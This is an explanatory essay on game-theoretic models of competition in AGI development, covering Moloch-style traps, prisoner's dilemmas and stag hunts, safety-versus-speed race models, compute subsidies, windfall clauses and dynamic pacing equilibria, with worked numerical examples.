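# Moloch-like outcomes in AGI development: how competition can lead to results nobody wants

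## Why a race can be stable when everyone would prefer to slow down

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build it, most of them in the United States and China, and both governments treat the technology as a source of national power. Many of the people involved think it could end in disaster, and some have asked for a slower pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites two such appeals: "Pacing the frontier", a July 2026 statement from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, and "We must pace the frontier", by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Pacing means deliberately developing more slowly so that safety work can keep up, while racing means developing as fast as possible.

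A race can continue even when all the racers dislike it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a reason. Each racer can be making its best available move, given what the others are doing, while together they produce a result that all of them consider worse than a slower race.

### Moloch

Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, gave traps of this kind their nickname in a 2014 essay, "Meditations on Moloch". Moloch is a god in the Hebrew Bible whose worshippers supposedly sacrificed children to him. Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, and Ginsberg got it from Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis*, according to Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025). Alexander writes as if someone were in charge to emphasize that nobody is. Ruby and Ravid's *Moloch*, a reference page on the AI Alignment Forum, describes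 such a trap as a bad Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice, and it can be bad for every player.

One of Alexander's examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. José Luis Ricón works through the numbers in a late 2015 response to the essay on his blog, Nintil. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each one's pollution cuts the monthly earnings of every farm on the lake by $1. When all 1,000 pollute, none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, so if everyone runs one, everyone makes $700. If one owner then switches his filter off, he saves $300 and loses $1 to his own pollution, so he makes $999 while the others drop to $699. Each of the other owners would also gain $299 by switching off, however many have already done so, and eventually every farm is polluting and earning nothing again.

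Another example is a hypothetical country with two rules. Every citizen must take electric shocks for eight hours a day, and all citizens must unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against the rules or fails to enforce them. Everyone hates the rules but obeys them because they expect everyone else to obey.

Both are bad Nash equilibria, but they differ in what would happen if everybody stopped at once. People in the shock country would stay stopped, since nobody wants to be the only one who goes back to the electrodes, while the owners on the lake would start cheating almost immediately.

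A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do, as polluting is on the lake. In a prisoner's dilemma, every player has a dominant strategy, yet all would do better if all did the opposite. In the AI version, racing is each side's dominant strategy, yet all prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game in 1950 at the Rand Corporation, which was interested in game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy, as Steven Kuhn recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

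The shock country is closer to a stag hunt, a game named after a passage in Rousseau and also called a trust dilemma or an assurance game. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can leave to catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter whose partner leaves gets nothing. In a stag hunt between AI developers, each side does best to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. The game therefore has a good equilibrium, in which both hold back, and a bad one, in which both race, while the prisoner's dilemma has only the bad one.

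### Careful or Fast

An invented example with two players, each with two choices, is enough to show how small the difference between these games can be. Researchers have published much more detailed models, in which developers choose how much safety to trade for speed, race over many rounds, or represent the United States and China.

Two equally capable developers each choose to be Careful or Fast. The prize for AGI is worth 100. If both make the same choice, they split it equally. If only one is Fast, that one gets 90 and the other gets 10. The chance of disaster is 0 if both are Careful, 0.10 if one is Fast and 0.15 if both are. A disaster destroys the prize, and each developer loses a further amount, L. Each cares only about its own average result. On average, a lone Fast developer gets 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × L, its Careful rival gets 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × L, and two Fast developers get 0.85 × 50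 − 0.15 × L each.

| L | Both Careful (each) | Only one Fast: the Fast one | Only one Fast: the Careful one | Both Fast (each) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 81 | 9 | 42.5 | Fast, whatever the rival does |
| 400 | 50 | 41 | −31 | −17.5 | The same as the rival |
| 800 | 50 | 1 | −71 | −77.5 | Careful, whatever the rival does |

When L is 0, going Fast raises a developer's payoff from 50 to 81 if the rival is Careful, and from 9 to 42.5 if the rival is Fast. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both go Fast and get 42.5 when both could have gotten 50 by being Careful. When L is 400, the game is a stag hunt, because Careful is the best reply to Careful (50 against 41) and Fast is the best reply to Fast (−17.5 against −31). (The payoff to Fast depends heavily on the rival's choice, whereas the hare hunter's catch in Brian Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt* depends only a little on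 the partner's, but the ranking of payoffs that defines the game is the same.) When L is 800, Careful is dominant, so both developers choose it.

Against a Careful rival, going Fast raises a developer's expected prize by 31 and its chance of losing L by 0.10, so it stops being worthwhile once 0.10 × L exceeds 31, at L = 310. Against a Fast rival, it raises the expected prize by 33.5 but the chance of losing L by only 0.05, because the rival has already created most of the danger. The threshold is then L = 670, so the possible loss must be more than twice as large to deter a developer whose rival is already racing.

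At L = 200, a disaster would make each developer lose the prize plus twice its value. Both developers would much prefer that both be Careful, yet both go Fast. Shared fear of disaster therefore doesn't rule out a trap in the race to AGI or guarantee eventual restraint, although people sometimes argue that it does. Everyone fears disaster whether L is 200, 400 or 800, but each value produces a different game.

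When L is between 310 and 670, the outcome depends on how likely each developer thinks its rival is to be Careful. At L = 400, being Careful is the better choice only if a developer thinks that chance is above 60%. At L = 500, a 31% chance is enough. A developer that has no idea what its rival will do, and so treats it as a coin toss, can expect to do equally well with either choice at L = 430. Below that, it should go Fast, even though both being Careful is an equilibrium that both developers prefer. Game theorists then call going Fast "risk-dominant".

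The developers may also disagree about L. Suppose one puts it at 200 and the other at 400, and each knows the other's estimate. The first, less worried developer goes Fast whatever the other does. The second would choose Careful if the first did, but it expects the first to go Fast, so it goes Fast too and gets −17.5 instead of −31. They end up racing, though both would have preferred mutual care. Kuhn's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a common knowledge prisoner's dilemma, in which only one player needs to have a dominant strategy, provided that the other can work out what that player will do.

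### What decides which game it is

The winner's advantage, meaning how much better it is to reach AGI first than second, matters at least as much as L. If the split is 60/40 instead of 90/10, the thresholds fall from 310 and 670 to 40 and 130.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue along these lines, using numbers that show only the order of preference. They begin with the outlook of people who want their own country to win, which gives a prisoner's dilemma: racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2, and holding back alone 0. They then argue that advocates of racing underrate the risks, and lower the mutual race from 2 to 1. This change by itself gives neither side a reason to hold back alone, because 1 still beats 0. They also lower racing alone from 4 to 3, because a small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone and rivals can steal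 a model or sabotage a project. They write that racing is then no longer dominant, but it is still never worse than holding back and sometimes better, so their final table is what Kuhn calls a weak prisoner's dilemma. It is on the border, like Careful and Fast at L = 310, and a slightly smaller winner's advantage would turn it into a stag hunt.

The outcome also depends on how much safety work slows a developer down. If the prize is still split 90/10, but a Careful developer falls only slightly behind and beats a Fast one 40% of the time, its expected share is 42 instead of 10, and the thresholds drop to 22 and 94. A safety method that adds a week can therefore put the same two developers in a different game from one that adds a year, even if both methods work equally well.

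A race can also be stable because the danger is shared. A developer is restrained only by the danger that its *own* speed adds, which may be a small part of the total. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the extreme case, in which the loss from a disaster appears identically in every player's payoff. The loss cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying, so even an enormous disaster deters no one. Similarly, if the chance of disaster is 0.15 whatever anyone does, going Fast is worth 34 more than being Careful, whether L is zero or a billion. Slowing down together would also be pointless in that case, since it would not make anyone safer. The race is a trap only if the danger rises with speed. A developer who believes that somebody else will build the dangerous system anyway is close to this position, as is the owner of one fish farm among a thousand.

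Even where a developer's speed does add danger, much of that danger falls on others. At L = 200, going Fast against a Careful rival adds 20 to the developer's own expected loss from disaster and 20 to the rival's, not counting losses to the rest of humanity. The harm to others is called the hazard externality, and a selfish developer has no reason to count it. If the developer counted the rival's loss as well as its own, going Fast would be a net loss, because the combined 40 exceeds the 31 it gains in prize.

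Whether rivals can observe each other matters much more in a stag hunt than in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. The example becomes a stag hunt at L = 400. If one developer moves first and visibly chooses Careful, its rival does too, because Careful gives it 50 and Fast only 41. At L = 0 the example is a prisoner's dilemma. The rival would respond to Careful by going Fast and getting 81, so the first developer goes Fast as well. Kuhn makes the general point that a visible first move settles a stag hunt between rational players but doesn't change the outcome of a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Unilateral restraint, which is slowing down or adding safeguards without any assurance that rivals will do the same, can therefore be a sensible first move in a stag hunt, but it gives the rival an advantage in a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint is harder to rely on in AI than in this example, where choices are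 final, because a company that is visibly careful in March can speed up in April.

This all assumes that the players would rather slow down together, and some may not. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that an actor who expects to win might rationally prefer the race, because cooperation would force it to share the prize. In the example, a developer sure of taking 80 of the prize in a mutual race expects 68 when L is 0, and prefers that to its 50 from mutual care until L reaches 120. Two rivals can both expect to win the same race, though at most one of them can be right. Speed may also have benefits of its own, such as earlier cures for diseases. If a mutual race raised the total prize to 120, each developer would expect 51 from it, one more than from mutual care. Game theorists call that ordering Deadlock, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*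 (2026) describes a race whose single rounds have it, so the trap appears only when the accumulated risk is counted.

### The objection that people are not that selfish

Ricón thinks Alexander's picture is too bleak because it implicitly assumes that people are 100% selfish. He suggests that niceness has a chance if they are only 95% selfish. The hosts of the podcast Very Bad Wizards similarly asked whether the essay ignores the work of Joe Henrich, who studies how cultures evolve norms of cooperation, and the economist Robert Frank, who has argued that emotions such as guilt help people keep commitments.

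In the example, the 95% figure means that each developer gives the other's result 5% of the weight it gives its own. This lowers the thresholds only slightly, from 310 and 670 to about 276 and 601. But developers can also care about people outside the race. Suppose a disaster would make a developer lose 100 and the rest of the world lose 20,000. If the developer gives those outsiders' losses the same 5% weight, it acts as though L were 1,100, and Careful is dominant. Ricón therefore seems right that a little concern for people in general could remove the whole problem.

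Concern for the world can also increase the winner's advantage, because a developer who thinks that its rival would use AGI badly has an unselfish reason to win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry states that the payoffs need not represent self-interest, and that people who rationally pursue any goals can end up in a prisoner's dilemma if their goals differ. This can happen even to two altruists, if each is convinced that the future is safer in their own hands. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that both Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies getting to AGI before authoritarian states.

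Ricón's other replies work better for some traps than for others. In his answer to the shock country, someone tells their family over dinner that the system is nonsense, the family agrees and does not kill them, and the idea spreads from one trusted group to the next until the rules collapse. One would hope to escape a stag hunt this way, since what the players lack is assurance that others will cooperate. But this requires people who already trust each other, and a developer at L = 400 who puts the chance of a Careful rival at 40% does not yet have that trust.

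On prisoner's dilemmas, he points out that most real ones repeat, so a player who cheats today can expect to be punished later. He adds that even actual prisoners often cooperate in experiments, although *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games*, a textbook chapter, reports that people playing the game tend to end up defecting. Repetition does help, but only if another round is likely enough. Suppose that the two developers compete for a fresh prize every year with L at 0, and that each will go Fast for good after the other's first breach. Being Careful is then worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least 81%. This argument fits AGI poorly, because the race is driven by the prospect of a winner so far ahead that there is no next round.

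Ricón's solution in the lake example is a contract. The owners agree to run filters on condition that everyone signs, and a court makes the agreement binding. Each owner now chooses between signing, which is worth $700, and carrying on as before, which is worth nothing. Anyone who signs and then cheats pays a fine. The AI equivalent is a speed limit or safety requirement that binds every competitor at once. When L is 0, a guaranteed fine of more than 33.5 for going Fast makes Careful dominant, without anyone having to become nicer or more frightened. Ricón acknowledges that the solution needs a court. Two companies in the same country have one, but there is no court above the United States and China that could make either pay.

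A court may not be necessary. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying shared resources that resembled Alexander's lake but had not been ruined. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users sustained for decades or centuries under rules they made themselves. At Alanya in Turkey, the fishers drew lots for fishing spots and then each moved along one spot a day, so that everyone had a turn at the good ones. Anyone who took someone else's spot would meet its rightful holder there, so enforcing the rules took almost no extra effort.

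Ostrom's cases are strong evidence that a group can end a trap without a ruler from outside. But the groups in them share features that the race to AGI has only partly. The users know who belongs to the group, which is roughly true of the few developers at the frontier. They keep newcomers out. One reader of Ricón's post pointed out that the fishers of Port Lameron Harbor defend their territory against outsiders, and that this is coercion too. The users can also watch each other easily, whereas a company can train a model out of its rivals' sight. They punish a first offence lightly and repeated offences more harshly, which is wise when the damage is a few stolen fish but much less so if the first offence could be the disaster.

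Ricón concluded that people are "mostly safe from Molochlike threats" for the time being, with two exceptions that he did not claim to have solved: a world of copied human minds competing with each other, and a badly designed superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field.

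## Models in which developers trade safety for speed

The example of Careful and Fast developers gives each developer only two options and takes the chances of disaster as given. Economists and AI researchers have built models in which each developer chooses how much safety to give up, and those choices together determine the chance of disaster. In the simplest models, each developer chooses once, before the race begins, without seeing its rivals' choices.

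### Racing to the Precipice

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that became a journal article in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to its team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect this chance, because the losers never finish their AIs.

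Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e, called "enmity", is how much worse the team considers a rival's success than its own. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The number µ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 10, that is small compared with the usual gaps in capability between teams, but if µ is 0.1, the least cautious team wins almost every race.

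Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. If both take full precautions, the leader wins and gets 1, while the laggard gets 0.5. But the laggard could win and get almost 0.8 by cutting its safety to just under 0.8. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety. If the leader cuts to 0.6, the laggard has to go below 0.4 to win, which would still give it almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it lets the leader win. If the leader cuts to 0.4, the laggard would get just under 0.2 by overtaking and 0.2 by staying behind, so it no longer has a reason to overtake. The leader then wins with a 60% chance of disaster, and the teams' payoffs are 0.4 and 0.2 instead of the 1 and 0.5 they would get with full precautions.

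The same reasoning applies to any gap, Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the laggard must go just below s − Δ to win, and winning is worth about s − Δ. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking is better for the laggard as long as s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader settles at Δ/e, or at full safety if the gap is at least as large as e. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the laggard's safety level in this equilibrium as (1 − e)Δ/e when the gap is smaller than e. In the example that is 0.2, which makes the two scores equal. The leader wins the tie, but it would lose if it became any more careful.

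Doubling the lead to 0.4 would raise the leader's safety to 0.8, while doubling enmity to 1 would lower it to 0.2. If two teams are level, neither takes any precautions.

### Teams, enmity and knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know nobody's, including their own. The latter may sound odd, but they thought it close to the state of AI research at the time, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might draw, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

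| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer under all three conditions, unless the risk is already zero. The race is safest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. With µ at 2, a team in that position gains only about 5 percentage points in its chance of winning by cutting its safety by 0.1. If it happens to be far ahead already, the cut only endangers a win it would have had anyway. But when two teams know they are level, each can win with the smallest cut, so they keep undercutting each other until neither has any safety left. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning a harm that comes from people learning something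 true.

But more information can sometimes lower the risk. With two teams, enmity at 0.5 and µ at 1, the chance of disaster is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each also knows the other's. Some rivals learn that their capabilities are far apart, so the leader can be careful and still win. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information in some conditions and keep it private in others, but they add that secrecy can undermine the trust an agreement needs. Today's developers are somewhere between private and public information. They can study each other's released models, but, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes, the capabilities of their internal models are often private.

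Adding teams makes the race more dangerous when capabilities are public or wholly unknown, unless the risk is zero. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%. In that case, only teams with low capability take risks, and such a team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

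### Adding luck

In this model the highest score always wins, even if the lead is only 0.001. In real research, a small lead doesn't guarantee a win. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of the set-up, but replace the teams with two states and add luck. A parameter they call decisiveness controls how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 60% of the time if decisiveness is 4, 73% if it is 10, and more than 99% if it is 50.

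Luck makes a large difference in the worst case, when two rivals know they are exactly level. They take no precautions if luck plays no part, but otherwise each chooses a safety level of 2 divided by the product of enmity and decisiveness, up to a maximum of 1, which is full safety. When decisiveness is lower, luck matters more and cutting corners does less to improve a rival's chance of winning. If enmity is 0.5, the safety level is 0.08 when decisiveness is 50, 0.4 when it is 10, and 1 when it is 4.

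Part of the information result depends on the assumption that luck plays no role. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information only in highly decisive races. In one example, with enmity at 0.9, public information becomes riskier at a decisiveness of 6, where a developer with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Below that, rivals are safer knowing each other's capabilities. Complete ignorance is at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability, however much luck there is. This finding is less useful because a developer can hardly avoid knowing how good its own models are.

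They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser runs dangerous tests too, both sides take fewer precautions, because part of the benefit of a state's precautions now comes when its rival wins, an outcome it values less. With enmity at 0.5 and both sides' precautions counting equally, two states that know nothing about capabilities choose safety levels a quarter lower than before, unless there is enough slack to stay at full safety. This version seems more realistic for AI, since a company in second place also trains and tests powerful models.

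### Splitting an industry among more firms

Armstrong and colleagues' finding that more competitors usually mean more danger does not hold in every model. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) studies players who decide how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make it stronger, but everyone suffers a catastrophe if the least restrained player crosses an unknown threshold. In this model, a single developer is safest and two are the most dangerous. Adding players beyond two reduces recklessness, because a little extra strength is less likely to decide who wins when there are many rivals.

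In Polborn's formula, two is the worst number of players only if the most reckless player would gain less from winning than it would lose in a catastrophe. If winning is worth more than that, a third player makes matters worse. People who think that AGI could kill everyone might well accept that the loss would be larger than the gain. But total recklessness by everybody is always an equilibrium in the model, because a player whose rivals have dropped all restraint would lose the contest by being careful, without making anyone safer.

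In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of what they call doom. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share of it goes to speed.

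Both conclusions can hold in a simple contest. Suppose that a firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total speed. A small increase in its speed then raises that chance at a rate of (1 − its share) / total speed. For two firms with a speed of 1 each, the rate is 0.25. If a third firm joins with its own speed of 1, the total rises to 3 and the rate falls to 0.22, so each firm has less reason to hurry. If three firms instead divide the original total of 2 equally, the rate rises to 0.33. The effect of an extra competitor therefore depends on whether it brings new resources or takes some of the existing ones. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that more labs make each lab race harder, provided that the number of labs doesn't change the industry's total danger at a given pace.

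In the 2026 model, the expected value to a firm of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative once the number of firms passes a critical level, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they use some of the extra resources for safety, but above the same critical number of firms it makes AGI more dangerous. Limits on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with only a few developers. The authors see more promise in having fewer competitors, and in a cautious government project that gives private firms a reason to be more careful too.

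They also think a firm can gain by promising to go slower, if rivals believe the promise, because the rivals should then slow down as well. This gives selfish firms a reason to want a rule that binds them all. A company may therefore be sincere when it calls for regulation, even though, as Bueno de Mesquita notes, it need not be acting out of public spirit.

### Cheaper computing power

Developers make much of their progress by buying computing power, or compute, and a government or chip supplier can influence its price. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide the compute they buy between performance and safety. More compute for safety makes a system safer, but higher performance can make safety harder to achieve. The authors call the cost of this trade-off the safety tax.

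Suppose performance grows with the square root of the compute used for it, and the odds of avoiding disaster grow with the square root of the compute used for safety. Doubling both amounts then raises performance by 41%. If each 1% of extra performance cuts the odds of avoiding disaster by 0.5%, those odds still improve by 19%. If it cuts them by 2%, they worsen by 29%. Cheaper compute therefore makes the race safer in the first case and more dangerous in the second.

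A large enough subsidy to a single developer makes the probability of disaster arbitrarily small, because its rivals can't keep up and it can spend its cheap compute on safety. A small subsidy may raise the risk, even if it goes to the more cautious developer, because the rival may cut corners to stay in the race. Subsidising the cautious developer is reliably better than subsidising its rival only if the rival thinks safety is far easier to achieve than the cautious developer does and the winner's system is the only source of danger.

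Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computing equilibria for many sets of numbers, but did not prove them. The claim that a large subsidy would bring near-perfect safety also depends on developers wanting performance only in order to win. A favoured developer that wanted powerful AI as soon as possible for its own sake would keep spending on performance even after its rivals had dropped out. This gap is serious if speed has benefits of its own, such as earlier cures for disease.

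### Promising to share the winnings

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams cut safety because winning is so much better than losing. A promise to share the winnings would narrow that difference. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed such a promise, called a windfall clause, under which a company commits to donating much of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack added this clause to the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021).

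The two teams from before have a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5. If both have promised to give half of the prize to causes that they each value at 80% of what keeping the money would be worth, the winner's success is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 to the winner and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65 to the loser. The difference between these values has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.25, which is 28% of what the winner gets, so the teams behave as if enmity were 0.28. The leader can raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.72 before the laggard has any reason to overtake.

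The pledge raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.65 and the laggard's from 0.2 to 0.47. If the teams pledge 65% of the prize, the leader can take full precautions, and the payoffs rise to 0.87 and 0.70. The leader then gives away most of its winnings but is still more than twice as well off, because without a pledge it had only a 40% chance of winning anything.

Bova and colleagues find that the more dangerous the race, the more reason companies have to sign the clause. They suggest that it take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no company risks being the only one bound by it. A leader far enough ahead to be fully safe anyway gains nothing from signing, but in this model its race isn't dangerous. They also cite evolutionary models, in which firms copy successful rivals and often ignore safety norms, and think that the clause would fit those too. *Strategic Preemption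 Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* studies a game about timing and likewise finds that sharing the prize weakens the incentive to deploy first.

Enforcing the pledge is harder. Bova and colleagues show that a company usually has no reason to leave the agreement in the middle of the race, when it learns how far ahead it is. But in the example, a team that has already won safely would have 0.87 if it paid and 1 if it kept everything. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with that much money and technology might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The pledge has no effect if rivals foresee this.

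Sharing profits also does little to reduce enmity that has other causes. A government that fears being dominated by another country's AGI would not be much reassured by a donation to global health. The model allows the prize to be power instead of money, as long as the winner can divide it, but military superiority is much harder to share than money.

### Does safety slow a developer down?

All these models depend on safety being a disadvantage in the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' version, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. If it reduced speed by only half a unit, a team 0.2 behind would have to give up twice as much safety to overtake, and the leader could hold 0.8 instead of 0.4. At a reduction of 0.4 or less, the leader would take full precautions. Safety can therefore slow developers somewhat without causing a race to the bottom, as long as the slowdown is small compared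 with the lead. Two exactly level teams would still cut safety to zero if it slowed them at all, unless luck played a part. If safety made a developer more likely to win, there would be no reason to cut it.

The argument that competition rewards safety is based on how ordinary product markets work. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while the three were at OpenAI, explains that customers pay less for unsafe products or don't buy them, and that companies selling them damage their reputations and may face lawsuits or stricter regulation. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were capable and safe. For such products, the safety tax can be zero or negative.

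Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they have not generally raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces make companies bear more of the cost of their failures. They add that coming first may not be much of an advantage, because later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Some studies of business suggest that these advantages often outweigh those of being early.

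Askell and colleagues nevertheless conclude that these incentives look weaker in AI than in other industries. Customers can't easily tell how safe a complicated model is, and its developer may not know either. Much of the harm could fall on people who never bought the product. A court can't make a company pay more than it has, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, a larger one costs it nothing more. A company that suddenly leapt years ahead could also gain an enormous advantage before customers or courts could react.

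Their reply seems strongest for the kind of danger the race models describe. A chatbot that gives wrong answers loses customers within weeks, but a model with a small chance of causing a catastrophe may have an excellent record until it does, so customers have no failures to react to. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) describes AI companies' general approach to catastrophic risk as "we'll deal with it when we get there", and proposes that governments require them to carry insurance, so that insurers would insist on minimum safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. It adds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence of how well these work in the long run.

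Much of a drug company's caution comes from regulators, who won't let it or its rivals sell a drug without trials. The comparison with medicine is therefore evidence that a common rule can make safety compatible with fierce competition, but much weaker evidence that competition would produce safety by itself.

Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit in order to examine the worst case. They don't believe this, since the people in a company generally care whether its products hurt anyone, and they warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling. They also suggest that AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead instead of to reach some final invention. A company in such a race keeps adjusting its level of safety to what its rivals do, rather than choosing it once.

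## Models of races that unfold over time

When developers can watch each other and change speed, each can make its own restraint depend on its rival's. Economists first studied such races for patents. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that a tiny head start can settle a race. If two firms would both lose money by competing to the end, and the one behind can never catch up in experience, the laggard quits at once because it knows it would have to quit later anyway. Competition survives if the laggard can leapfrog the leader, either through a lucky breakthrough or because the leader learns of its progress only after a delay. Losing a patent race costs a firm only money, but in the AI models going too fast can ruin every competitor, so the main question is who slows down rather than who drops out.

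### Racing ahead of safety

Drew Fudenberg returned to the subject with Andrew Koh in September 2026. In their model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. Meanwhile, safety research raises a threshold at a fixed speed, g, which is between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as neither firm is above the threshold. When the more capable firm is a distance D above it, the hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster arrives, is

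λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D).

Here λ₀ is the danger that appears as soon as a firm crosses the threshold, and φ(D) is extra danger that can grow with the distance. A disaster ends both firms' profits forever. The less capable firm adds nothing to the hazard. Pausing doesn't remove the danger until the threshold catches up, because existing capabilities remain dangerous.

Before a disaster, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate

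exp(αA − βB).

A firm's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow if they advance together.

Suppose α is 0.20, β is 0.10 and g is 0.5, with time in years. The hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, and the firms discount future profits at 15% a year. The two firms are level, exactly at the threshold. If both pace at the threshold's speed, their profits grow by 5% a year and they are safe. If both race, their profits grow by 10% a year, but they face the hazard. Pacing is therefore better for both once the hazard exceeds the 0.05 of extra growth from racing, or roughly a 5% chance of disaster per year.

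| Hazard per year | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | Which can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 14.3 | Only racing |
| 0.075 | 10 | 8 | Both |
| 0.15 | 10 | 5 | Only pacing |

The values are multiples of a firm's current annual profit.

Below 0.05, pacing can't last. A firm that always races gets at least what it would get if both firms raced, whatever its rival does, because the rival can't go faster than a firm that is racing.

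Above a hazard of 0.05, pacing is an equilibrium if firms respond to each other. In the strategy Fudenberg and Koh study, a firm that falls behind races until it catches up. A firm that breaks away and keeps racing therefore faces the full danger of a race without gaining a lasting lead. At a hazard of 0.075, breaking away is worth 8 to the firm instead of 10.

But racing is also an equilibrium until the hazard reaches 0.10. Suppose a firm at the threshold is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed, it is safe until the rival catches up, but the growth from its own progress falls from 0.20 to 0.10. The rival's speed is the same either way, so β drops out of the comparison, and slowing down is worthwhile only if it avoids a hazard of more than 0.10. A leader with a three-month lead could stay at the threshold for six months. At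 a hazard of 0.15, it would give up about 5% of its later profits to avoid about a 7% chance of disaster.

Between 0.05 and 0.10, the firms are in a stag hunt. A firm may lose little by slowing down first, because it can speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives an example, with different numbers, in which a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, and gets only 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. If the rival instead slowed down too after catching up, the firm would gain about 7%. Slowing down first is therefore better on average if the chance of the rival joining in is above about 17%.

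Pacing is harder to reach if capabilities are already far above the threshold. Equally capable firms would have to pause until the threshold caught up, while profits stayed flat and the danger continued. In the example with a hazard of 0.075, the pause is worthwhile only if it lasts less than about two years; at a hazard of 0.20, the limit is about five years. Two firms that would have paced if they had started at the threshold may therefore keep racing because they are already too far above it.

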